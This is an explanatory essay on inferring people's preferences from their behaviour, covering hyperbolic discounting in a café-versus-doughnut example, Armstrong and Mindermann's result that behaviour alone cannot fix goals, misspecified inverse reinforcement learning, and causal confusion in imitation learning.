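People also make good plans and then abandon them. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Another branch of the doughnut chain was closer to where she started, so if she had wanted a doughnut all along, she walked further than she needed to. Beth starts from the same place with similar tastes, but she takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop and eats at the café.

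*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that infers from walks like these what the walker likes, what she believes and how easily she gives in to temptation. If a man smokes daily and wishes he could quit, a Boltzmann model, which treats lapses as random noise, might predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what he values.

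### Why the café loses at the last corner

The program assumes hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses much of its value over the first short delay and relatively little over each further one. A reward d steps away is worth its full value multiplied by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply the person discounts.

Suppose k is 1 and each step is a day. Someone choosing between $100 now and $110 tomorrow compares 100 with 110/2 = 55, and takes the $100. If both payments are a month further off, she compares 100/31 ≈ 3.23 with 110/32 ≈ 3.44, and prefers to wait for the $110. But when the thirtieth day comes, she is back to comparing 100 with 55, and changes her mind. (Few people discount money this steeply, but a smaller k can produce the same reversal with other sums.)

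Exponential discounting never causes such a reversal, because each day of delay removes the same fraction of the value. At 5% a day, the $110 is worth 4.5% more than the $100 whether the payments are a month away or about to arrive.

*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online book by Evans, Stuhlmüller and two colleagues, includes a street map for Alice and Beth. The nearer doughnut shop is 4 steps from the start, the further one is 5, and the café is 7 by the direct route or 9 by the long one. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10, the café is worth 22, and k is 2. The table shows Alice taking the direct route.

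| Steps walked | Doughnut: steps away | Doughnut: value now | Café: steps away | Café: value now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.91 | 7 | 1.47 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.11 | 6 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.43 | 5 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.00 | 4 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.33 | 3 | 3.14 |

At the start, the café also beats the nearer doughnut shop, which is worth 10/9 ≈ 1.11. Alice prefers the café for four steps and then, at the last corner, prefers the doughnut. The full values of the two meals have not changed. (The paper's model gives each meal two values, one on arrival and one a step later, so that a doughnut can be pleasant to eat and regrettable afterwards. A single value is enough to show the reversal.)

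### Naive and sophisticated planners

Alice is a naive planner, who assumes she will keep ranking the meals as she does now. Beth is a sophisticated planner, who correctly predicts how she will rank them later. Beth knows she would give in at the last corner, so she expects the direct route to end at a doughnut worth 0.91. The nearer doughnut shop is worth 1.11 and the long route to the café is worth 22/19 ≈ 1.16, so she takes the long route.

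In the program, this difference comes down to one number. To value an action, the planner adds its discounted reward to the rewards she expects from her later actions:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

U is the full value of doing a in state s, and E is an average over what may happen next. The naive planner predicts her next action a′ with the delay at d + 1, as if she will still measure delays from today. The sophisticated planner predicts it with the delay reset to 0, because when she takes that action, she will measure delays from then. Both choose their actual actions with d at 0.

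*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) adds a third type, the resolute planner. In its example, joining a gym costs 1, exercising a step later costs 16, and the benefit a step after that is worth 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than staying at home. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. A naive planner joins and never exercises, while a sophisticated one foresees this and doesn't join. A resolute planner joins and exercises because she sticks to the preferences she started with.

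### Inferring tastes, beliefs and weakness together

An observer doesn't know in advance what kind of planner the walker is, so the program models many possible walkers. They differ in how much they value each meal, which places they believe are open, their discount rate k, their level of random noise, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or don't discount at all. The program first assigns equal probability to every setting within a chosen range, then uses inverse planning to infer the walker's faults along with her goal.

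The program infers from Alice's walk that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a doughnut, but not too much more. With k at 2, doughnuts worth 10 and no noise, the café must be worth more than 16.7, or she would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop, and less than 23.3, or she would have walked on at the corner.

Beth's walk allows a narrower range of values for the café. It must be worth at least 21.4 to her, or she wouldn't turn onto the long route when she reached it. It must also be worth less than 23.3, or there would be no temptation to avoid.

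A simpler explanation for Beth's route is that it passes a noodle shop. Suppose the shop is closed today and the observer doesn't know whether Beth knew. She may have wanted noodles, found the door locked and settled for the café. Her walk is good evidence that she likes noodles if she strongly believed the shop was open, but it is no evidence of how much she likes them if she knew it was closed. The program has to consider her beliefs and tastes together, because she could have taken the same walk whether the café was her favourite or only her second choice.

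### Two doughnuts and one salad

In the paper's third example, the same person makes three trips. She eats at the doughnut chain twice and at the café once, taking Beth's long route to get there. The program still gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose someone who prefers the café but is easily tempted would get a doughnut on half of such trips and take the long route on 10% of trips like the one where she did. Someone who prefers doughnuts would get one 90% of the time and take the long route by mistake 2% of the time. If the two are equally likely beforehand, the products are 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025 and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02 ≈ 0.016, which gives a 61% chance that she prefers the café. If mistaken detours happened only 1% of the time, the chance would be 76%. Evans and colleagues found the same tendency in their program. The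 probability it gave for the café rose as they made high noise less likely at the outset.

A model without discounting infers that Alice prefers doughnuts. It has to treat her trip to the café as noise, and with that much noise it can predict little about where she will eat next. It also can't explain her walk by any ranking of the meals, because the nearer shop sold the same doughnuts.

The online book shows the same problem with a student who has ten days to finish a task and keeps putting it off. With two days left, a model without discounting gives a probability near 1 that the task isn't worth the effort to her and 0.005 that she will do it at the last minute. A model that allows for naive discounting puts the last-minute chance at about 0.2. When she does finish, the first model can fit her behavior only if she is extremely erratic and valued the task highly all along. The second model's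 estimate of how much she values the task also rises, but its estimate of how erratic she is hardly changes.

A probability of 0.59 is still close to even, so it is weak evidence that this person prefers the café. But it does show that counting her meals is an unreliable way to find out what she likes.

### How people explain the same walks

Evans and colleagues also asked people about the walks. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and had already seen her go efficiently to the café twice. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3: that she gave in to temptation, that she avoided temptation, that she wanted variety, or that she simply liked doughnuts or a long walk. People rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's.

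In the first experiment, the earlier trips showed that the walker liked the café, and the researchers supplied explanations drawn from those people wrote most often in a pilot study. In the second, each person saw a single walk, with no information about the walker's tastes or knowledge, and wrote their own explanations. Alice's walk was shown to 31 people and Beth's to 40. The program and the participants had the same top three explanations for each walk, but temptation now ranked below explanations based on false beliefs or simple preferences. Some people suggested that Alice hadn't known about the nearer doughnut shop, or that she liked the further one more.

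The program ranks temptation lower because that explanation works only for a narrow range of values, like the 21.4 to 23.3 that Beth's walk required. People may sense this too, or they may just find a closed noodle shop easier to think of.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54% said that the walker preferred the café. The paper compares this with the program's 59% and gives a margin of error of 7 points. For 50 yes-or-no answers, a 95% margin should be about 14 points, so the majority may be due to chance. The two figures also measure different things, since participants who were each 59% sure of the café would all have chosen it. The result is still evidence against the idea that people just count meals, since many more would then have said doughnuts.

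### Which preference is Alice's own?

Alice set out intending to eat at the café, but by the time she opened the door of the doughnut shop, she intended to buy a doughnut. She didn't go in by accident, and nothing suggests she did so out of habit. The observer can therefore identify both intentions but still not know which preference to count as hers, for example when choosing which restaurants to recommend.

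The program can't determine this because its designers chose the answer in advance. They defined her preference as the value of each meal before discounting, and treated discounting as a bias. The 0.59 is therefore the probability that she prefers the café by that definition.

She may also have had a good reason to change her mind, such as the smell of a fresh batch. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2026) shows that a revised choice is weaker evidence of inconsistency than economists had assumed, because people may learn something between the two choices. Under one common assumption about preferences, the evidence rules out consistency only if the later ranking of some pair of options is always the reverse of the earlier one, which is rare. Strack and Taubinsky add that researchers can identify inconsistency if they can measure how much each option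 is worth to the person in terms of something else, such as money.

Learning doesn't explain every case, though. Columbia University's lecture slides *Time Preferences* describe an experiment in which 60% of thirsty people chose juice now over twice as much in five minutes. When both options were delayed by another twenty minutes, only 30% chose the smaller amount. New information about the juice is unlikely to explain the difference.

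If Alice is like these drinkers, there is a good case for her earlier preference. At the start, both meals are some way off, so she is mostly comparing the meals themselves. At the corner, she prefers the doughnut only because it is closer. Economists who study this kind of discounting usually use people's long-run preferences to judge whether a policy makes them better off. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a different reason to favor reflection, arguing that a desire is more truly a person's own if she wants to be moved by it. A smoker who craves a cigarette and wishes he didn't is in conflict with his own desire.

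People's precautions can show that they take this view of themselves. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018), which explains such conflicts by two competing systems in the mind, gives the example of paying a personal trainer to force you out of bed at six. Someone who expected to change her mind only for good reasons wouldn't pay to prevent it. Beth accepts two extra steps for the same reason that people pay the trainer.

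But a commitment shows only that the earlier self wanted to get her way. The online book points out that a person's present self benefits from foreseeing what her later selves will do, while they benefit if she fails to foresee it. The self who plans the salad doesn't have to eat it, and her plan may come more from guilt or from what her friends eat than from what she cares about. People can also regret having been too strict with themselves.

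Some writers deny that hyperbolic discounting is a bias. Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, argues that it may be rational because a promised reward might never arrive. Someone unsure how far to trust a promise could reasonably discount the first few days steeply and later ones less, since a promise that has held for a month will probably hold for another day. This uncertainty would justify the shape of the discount curve, but not changing your mind on the thirtieth day, when the promise has held as you hoped.

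An observer who sides with the calm Alice's "earlier preference" also has to decide how early it must be. Suppose the café is worth 15 to Alice instead of 22. At the start, it is then worth 15/15 = 1 and the nearer doughnut is worth 1.11, so she goes straight for the doughnut and never plans to eat at the café. The program's definition still makes the café her real preference, because 15 is more than 10. Two steps further back, she would have preferred the café too.

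Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Alice chooses the café from a distance and the doughnut close up, so neither counts as better. This rule respects all her choices, but it gives no advice when they conflict, which is when she might want some. Skalse and Abate point out that once preferences reverse, there is no single answer to which policy is best. They also prove that even unlimited observation of a hyperbolic discounter generally leaves too much uncertainty to work out what she would do if she discounted exponentially. This makes it hard to act on her calm preferences, even for someone who has decided to.

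In Rasmusen's (2012) model, a person gives up a vice and a future self compensates her present self, so that no self loses. At the corner, Alice values the doughnut at 3.33 and the café at 3.14, so any immediate treat worth more than 0.19 would keep her walking. In return, she would later have to give up part of what she gains from the better meal.

The case for the reflective preference is fairly strong when someone repeatedly binds herself in advance and regrets her lapses, as the smoker does, but weak when the only evidence is a single walk like Alice's. If Alice is a naive discounter, however, she wrongly predicted what she would do at the corner, and that was a mistake whichever preference is hers. Evans's 2015 thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, distinguishes people's actual preferences from their informed ones, and Alice was not informed about what she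 would do at the corner.

Telling her about it won't necessarily send her to the café. If the café is worth 22 to her, she will take the long route, as Beth did. If it is worth 20, the long route is worth only 20/19 ≈ 1.05, and she will go straight to the nearer doughnut shop. Either way, she will no longer walk five steps for a doughnut she could have had in four.

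## One set of choices, many possible goals

To infer that Alice preferred the café, the observer had to assume something about how she plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can't infer what a person wants or how well they pursue it from behaviour alone, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

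### Three women who always drink tea

A woman always chooses tea over coffee. She may love tea and be good at getting what she wants. She may love coffee but always pick the option she likes least. Or she may not care what she drinks and just follow a fixed routine. Her behaviour would be the same in each case.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe these possibilities with a short equation:

p(R) = π

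R is the person's reward function, π is her policy, and p is her planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Any pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π is a decomposition of the policy, one way to divide her behaviour into what she wants and how she tries to get it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching her for longer would add nothing.

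Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

They then give three decompositions that fit any policy:

| Pair | Planner | Reward function | The tea drinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_g, R_π) | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Loves tea |
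| (−p_g, −R_π) | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Loves coffee and always thwarts herself |
| (p_π, 0) | Returns π whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Has a routine and no preference |

The planner −p does what p would do if every reward had the opposite sign, so −p(R) = p(−R). The two minus signs in the second row cancel out. For the same reason, if a pair (p, R) fits someone's behaviour, so does (−p, −R).

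Armstrong and Mindermann call all three pairs degenerate, even the one with the sensible-sounding tea lover. A complete policy covers everything the woman does, including dropping cups and turning off at the old exit on her way to work. R_π gives a reward of 1 for all of it, so on this account she has never made a mistake.

Bayes' rule helps only if the observer already has a view about her planner. Suppose the observer thinks she is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, and is 95% sure that she always chooses what she prefers rather than always choosing the opposite. Once she picks tea, the chance that she prefers it is 95%. That is just the observer's initial confidence in her planner, and as with the clerk's swapped labels, a thousand more cups of tea would not change it.

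Someone who wants to help her might look for a policy that is reasonably safe whatever she prefers. The usual measure of safety here is regret, the difference between the best result anyone could achieve for her and the result that the helper's policy achieves:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V^π(R)

In this formula, π is the helper's policy, V^π(R) is the total reward that policy is expected to bring her, and V*(R) is the most any policy could bring. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret.

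Suppose the helper serves one drink, and each drink is worth between −1 and 1 to her. The worst possible regret is 2, from serving a drink worth −1 when the other is worth 1. A helper who always serves tea risks a regret of 2. Choosing by coin toss reduces the worst-case expected regret to 1, because she then gets 0 on average when the better drink would have given her 1. No policy can reduce it further.

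This bound describes the worst case and does not account for how likely it is. A helper who is 95% sure that the person chooses what she likes has little reason to toss a coin.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor, doesn't solve this problem. Scientists use the principle to choose among the infinitely many theories that fit any set of observations. It doesn't solve the problem here even though the perverse coffee lover seems a needlessly complicated explanation.

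They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity. The argument has four steps:

1. Every decomposition contains the policy, because applying p to R produces π. No decomposition can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for π.
2. A degenerate decomposition is the program for π plus a few lines. The routine, for example, needs only a planner that ignores its input and a reward function that always returns 0.
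3. The degenerate decompositions are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code. Any sensible decomposition therefore has an opposite that is about as simple, in which the person wants the reverse of everything.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these steps for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also argue, but do not prove, that the decomposition most people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable decomposition has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why this effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable decomposition would also have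 to settle questions that people disagree about. Nobody has yet found a simple rule for separating wants from mistakes, although many have tried.

These arguments are plausible, but the main conclusion holds even if they are wrong, because the reasonable account would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones and Occam's razor still couldn't single it out. If the arguments are right, Occam's razor strongly favours the wrong answer. Under the standard version, each extra bit of program halves the probability, so an account 100 bits longer starts out about 10³⁰ times less likely.

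### Trying to break the tie

One objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the right decomposition is written "0" and all the others are enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and add that there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. But they reply that their proof needs only operations such as finding the largest number in a list or reversing a sign, which are short in any ordinary language. Inventing a language that favours the right answer would also require already knowing that answer.

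Small differences in description length matter if each extra bit halves the probability. If the minus signs add ten bits, the perverse coffee lover becomes about a thousand times less likely than the tea lover. But engineers often describe goals as costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise, and in a language built for their work, the tea lover's description might need the extra signs. The difference in probability would then come from the notation rather than from anything about the woman.

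Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either. The routine runs as fast as the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the other two pairs can be nearly as fast.

Another suggestion is to look at how the person reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a full house, whose opponent has been betting confidently and can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. She calls, which ends the hand. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to seduce him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Both goals lead her to call, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

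If she were a computer program, an observer could read the code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%, while the other would estimate it from her opponent's behaviour and call if it was below 50%. Armstrong and Mindermann think this approach is worth pursuing, but it works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance. Brains have no such labels, and a neuroscientist who identifies a pattern of activity with wanting has probably done so by comparing it with what people choose or say, which assumes that those choices or statements reveal what they want.

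Asking her what she wants raises the same problem, because her answer is another action. A woman whose planner reverses everything could love coffee and insist that she loves tea. The researchers could infer from the cinema-goers' low ratings that they disliked the stale popcorn only by assuming that people give low ratings to things they dislike. That is a very good assumption, but the researchers didn't get it from observing people eat.

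### What people take for granted

People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Nobody who sees a man drop a cup while laying the table thinks he wanted it broken. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this agreement doesn't refute the theorem, which applies to people too. If people agree, they must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They define what counts as a person's goal or as a mistake, and behaviour alone can't establish them. One example is that people usually choose what they like when the choice is easy. Another is the doughnut program's rule that the walker's real preference for a meal is its value before discounting.

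People don't share all of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. In a 1974 experiment, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Shared assumptions can also mislead. For example, Knobe's participants apparently let blame affect their judgements of what the chairman intended.

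Still, a few uncontroversial assumptions narrow the possibilities considerably. If the tea drinker usually picks what she likes, she isn't perverse. If she also plans the same way when the tea is bad, an observer can spoil the tea to find out whether she is following a routine. The theorem is therefore no reason to stop inferring goals from behaviour, but it does mean that whoever builds a system to do so has to choose the assumptions, and more data won't correct a bad choice.

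### Learning the planner from known goals

An observer who knows a person's goal in some situations can work out how that person turns goals into actions, then use this to infer their goals in other situations. For example, someone could tell the clerk where a batch of letters belongs. If he then puts every letter in the other pigeonhole, he has the labels swapped, and the observer can allow for this when the clerk sorts his own letters.

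Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn biases in this way by training a neural network to act as the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two assumptions that make such learning possible. One is that the observer has examples with known rewards to train on. The other is that people are roughly rational, so the network can start as a nearly rational planner and then adjust to fit people's behavior. The method improved very little on assuming Boltzmann rationality, which Shah and colleagues blamed on the network being less reliable than exact planning.

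Even a better network would need the normative assumption that a person plans the same way for goals she is given as for her own. That assumption would fail if the clerk sorted his employer's letters carelessly and his own carefully.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) asked how much an observer could gain from knowing someone's biases exactly. They used simulated people because they had no way to check an inferred reward function against a real person's true one. They found, surprisingly, that irrational behaviour can reveal more about a person's reward function than rational behaviour can.

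In one simulation, a driver with one of four reward functions had to merge into a lane between two cars. If she planned seven steps ahead, she merged in much the same way whichever reward function she had. If she planned only three or five steps ahead and cared enough about speed, she drove off the road to overtake the car in front. An observer who knew how far ahead she planned could therefore learn something about her goals from her bad driving. The observer's remaining uncertainty was equivalent to choosing between two reward functions when she planned three steps ahead, and between almost four when she planned seven.

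Similarly, if the tea drinker is perfectly rational, she always chooses tea, whether she likes it slightly more than coffee or much more. If she is Boltzmann-rational, she chooses coffee less often the more she prefers tea, so we can estimate the strength of her preference from how often she chooses coffee.

These benefits depend on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the observer assume Boltzmann rationality but gave the simulated person some other bias, the inference was sometimes worse than making no inference at all. The observer often did better than that when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong degree, for example that a short-sighted driver looked further ahead than she did.

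Researchers can check an estimate of a language model's preferences by first telling the model what to value. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) did this with Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They wrote personas that gave different weights to the model's own earnings, a partner's earnings, equality and the environment. Of these personas, 23 had exact numerical targets. The models then played three games about contributing money or sharing a resource. A program used their choices to estimate their preferences along with five possible faults, such as looking only one step ahead or repeating the last move.

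The estimated weights correlated with the targets at between 0.87 and 0.92, depending on the game. The program also predicted new choices better than a version that assumed nearly perfect planning. But some estimates were far off. For personas that cared only about the environment, the target environmental weight was 1, but the average estimate in the resource-sharing game was 0.42. The models may not have followed the persona in that game, or the game may have been a poor test, since taking less of the resource can both protect the environment and increase a player's earnings.

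Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating preferences and faults together doesn't separate them uniquely. Their program excludes a perverse planner by not allowing β to be negative, and it favours good planning unless the choices suggest otherwise. These normative assumptions are reasonable, but the high correlations can't confirm that they would suit a person whose goals nobody wrote down.

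### How wrong the model may be

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. In an essay on misspecified models (those that leave out the true explanation), Steinhardt and Evans describe a program that infers people's goals from what they type. If the program doesn't account for forgetting, it may infer that someone who keeps forgetting her passwords enjoys resetting them.

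Better predictions don't always mean better inferences. In another of their examples, a woman spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes her real goal could get all 100 right, but a small mistake about how the task leads to the goal might bring it below 99. An observer who picked the more accurate model would then infer the wrong goal, and would be surprised if she took a shortcut.

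Observing people in more varied situations would expose that mistake, but more variety doesn't always help. Steinhardt and Evans also describe a smoker who would carry on smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour in many situations, but it may still be false. They suggest that people's choices after careful reflection may be a better guide to their values, but this is another normative assumption.

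Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors about the planner are harmless. Inverse reinforcement learning is the usual computer science term for inferring a reward function from behaviour. Suppose the observer assumes a planner f, but the person uses g. With unlimited data, the observer will settle on a reward function R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*), where R* is the true reward function. The error is harmless if R_H is always close enough to R*.

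Skalse and Abate use two standards for "close enough". Under the looser standard, R_H and R* must have the same best policies. Under the stricter one, they must rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed planner | Errors that still give the right best policies | Errors that still give the right ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None; the ranking is uncertain even without an error |
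| Boltzmann | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy, which trades reward against randomness | Some, but they are hard to describe simply | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

The Boltzmann model can therefore be wrong about how often people make mistakes and still identify what is best for them, as long as the best action is always the most common one. That condition fails for the woman who preferred tea but drank coffee on 70 mornings out of habit.

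The observer also has to know how much the person discounts the future. Suppose a woman is equally likely to take a snack worth 8 now or to wait two steps for a meal. If a reward keeps 90% of its value for each step of delay, the meal must be worth 8/0.81 ≈ 9.9 to her. An observer who thinks it keeps only 50% will put the meal at 8/0.25 = 32, and may advise her to give up an immediate treat worth 20 for it. Skalse and Abate prove that nearly all models fail if the observer is wrong about discounting or about what each action leads to. But they use a strict standard, counting any difference in the best policies as a failure. They expect small errors of this kind to do little harm, but didn't analyse them.

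In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that a small error in an observer's model of human behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. Their result applies where actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of observed actions and any margin of error, there could be a person whose behaviour stays within that margin of the assumed model, but whose reward function the observer infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

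To construct such a person, they change her behaviour at exactly the actions in the data. In their example, the observer has seen one action. The person follows the assumed model, except that under a narrow range of goals she is a billion times more drawn to that action and its closest neighbours. If that neighbourhood is small enough, the model is almost right overall, even though it is wrong about the one action the observer has seen. Real people are unlikely to have quirks that match an observer's data so precisely.

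Their good news is a limit on the error when people's behaviour changes smoothly with their goals:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here θ* stands for the numbers that define the true reward function and θ̃ for the observer's estimate of them. D measures how much the assumed probabilities of actions differ from the real ones, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The constant c is larger when the probability of an action falls off more sharply as the reward function moves away from the one that best explains it. If the observer improves the model enough to cut D to a quarter, the limit on the distance between θ̃ and θ* halves.

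The formula requires that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less inclined to choose it over the others. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this condition fails. The limit can also be too loose to be useful. For short-sighted people, they show that D is at most 2nM/((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)) times the difference between the assumed discount factor γ₁ and the real one γ₂, where n is the number of actions and M is the largest reward. With two actions, a largest reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the limit is 20, and a D that high would mean the model was wrong about almost everything.

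The researchers' experiments are more encouraging than that figure. They recorded ten people steering a simulated spacecraft to a landing pad, and had a program infer where the pad was. People often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The more closely the program's model matched how people flew, the better it located the pad, and small errors in the model never led to huge errors in the estimate. But the researchers could steadily improve the model using recordings of flights in which they knew the pad's position. They also assumed that only one reward function fits once the planner is known, which leaves out part of the uncertainty that other researchers worry about.

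### Known goals and unknown beliefs

Even an observer who knows a person's goal and planner may be unable to predict what that person will do in new circumstances. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study this problem in AI systems. They assume that the system always chooses what it expects to work best, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where people have observed it. They don't specify the system's world model, which is its internal account of what causes what.

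In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, for patients whose blood pressure affects how well they do. In the records, two patients in five have good blood pressure. Treatment B works for all of these patients and treatment A for half of them. Among the other patients, each treatment works for a third. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. These patients may not respond like those who had good blood pressure without the drug, so treatment B may not be the better choice for them, even though it works for every patient with good blood pressure in the records.

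Bellot and colleagues give two world models that match the records exactly. In one, treatment B would work for 80% of the patients on the second drug and treatment A for 20%. In the other, treatment B would work for 40% and treatment A for 80%. An observer with only the records can't tell which model the system uses, or therefore which treatment it will choose.

Past behaviour does narrow the possibilities. Bellot and colleagues calculate that, in any world model consistent with the records, treatment B's success rate is between 40 points lower and 80 points higher than treatment A's. They also give a formula for when an observer can rule out a decision. Ruling one out is more likely to be possible if the new circumstances were common in the records. In the hospital, the formula rules out neither treatment. The staff would have to find out what the system predicts for patients on the second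 drug, or try the system on some of their cases and check its choices before acting on them.

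## A driving program that watched the brake light

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knew what a person would do in every situation and still couldn't tell what she wanted. Imitation learning seems to avoid this problem, because it trains a system to reproduce a demonstrator's actions without inferring their purpose. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the system is given situations paired with the demonstrator's actions and learns to predict the action from the situation. A car or robot then acts on the predictions.

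The system still has to work out which parts of each situation the demonstrator was responding to. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains the difficulty with a thought experiment. Two programs learn to drive from the same recordings of a good driver. Program A sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Program B sees the same pictures with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only B drives well on the road, because A has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light comes on only after someone brakes.

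This is causal confusion, in which an imitator relies on something that accompanied the demonstrator's actions but did not cause them. The driver braked for pedestrians, as she meant to, so the learner has no slip, habit or false belief to discount. A child who copies an adult's useless tap is copying something the adult did, whereas here the misleading pattern comes from the car's brake light.

### Why the fault doesn't show in testing

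Engineers usually test a program like this on recordings they held back from training, but that doesn't help here, because the brake light follows the driver's foot in those recordings too. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second, the driver brakes once a minute for five seconds, and the light follows her foot one picture late. The rule "brake if the light is on" would be wrong on only two of the 600 pictures in each minute, one when she starts braking and one when she stops. It would be right 99.7% of the time, on the training and held-back recordings alike. A program that watched for pedestrians and misjudged one picture in a hundred would get a lower score.

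On the road, the brake light depends on whether the program brakes. The light is off at first, so the program doesn't brake, and the light stays off. The program's two errors a minute hardly affected its score, but they came at the only moments when the driver changed what she was doing.

A pedestrian in the road causes the driver to brake, and braking turns on the brake light. The pedestrian is usually still there a moment later, so the driver is usually still braking when the light is on. The light is therefore correlated with braking, although it has no effect on the driver.

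Statisticians distinguish between observing a value and setting it. P(brake | light on) is how often the driver brakes when the light happens to be on, which is 49 pictures out of 50, or 98%. P(brake | do(light on)) is how often she would brake if somebody switched the light on by hand. This intervention cuts the light off from its usual causes, so the light no longer shows what she was doing a moment ago. She would brake as often as she does overall, in 50 pictures out of 600, or about 8%. Putting a pedestrian in the road, however, would make her brake.

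An imitator must answer the second kind of question, because once it is driving, the light no longer depends on the expert's decisions. De Haan and colleagues write the general question as P(A | do(X)), where A is the expert's action and X is the situation. They prove that, under mild assumptions, an imitator that always answers it correctly must have identified the right causes.

Recordings alone may not be enough to find those causes. In a simulated task where a car has to climb a hill, the researchers measured how much information each variable carried about the expert's action. The two real causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits, and an irrelevant variable carried 0.65. A standard statistical method tests whether a variable still adds information once the previous situation and action are known. The previous situation and action largely determined the current one, so none of the three variables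 added more than 0.03 bits, and the method would have found no cause for the expert's actions.

### More information, worse driving

The brake light is only an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues measured the effect in the hill task, a hopping robot and three Atari games. The demonstrators were trained programs. In one version of each task, the imitator was also shown the demonstrator's previous action, as an extra number or as a symbol in a corner of the screen. Imitators without this extra information approached the demonstrator's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the extra information made the imitator better at predicting demonstrations it hadn't been trained on, but worse at playing.

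The cited driving results come from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). The driving programs learned from 2.5 million pictures recorded in the video game Grand Theft Auto V while the game's own navigation system drove. Some also received the car's recent path. When a car got stuck or stopped for 30 seconds, the game took over, which counted as an intervention.

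| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-back driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Average distance between interventions | 144.92 | 268.95 |
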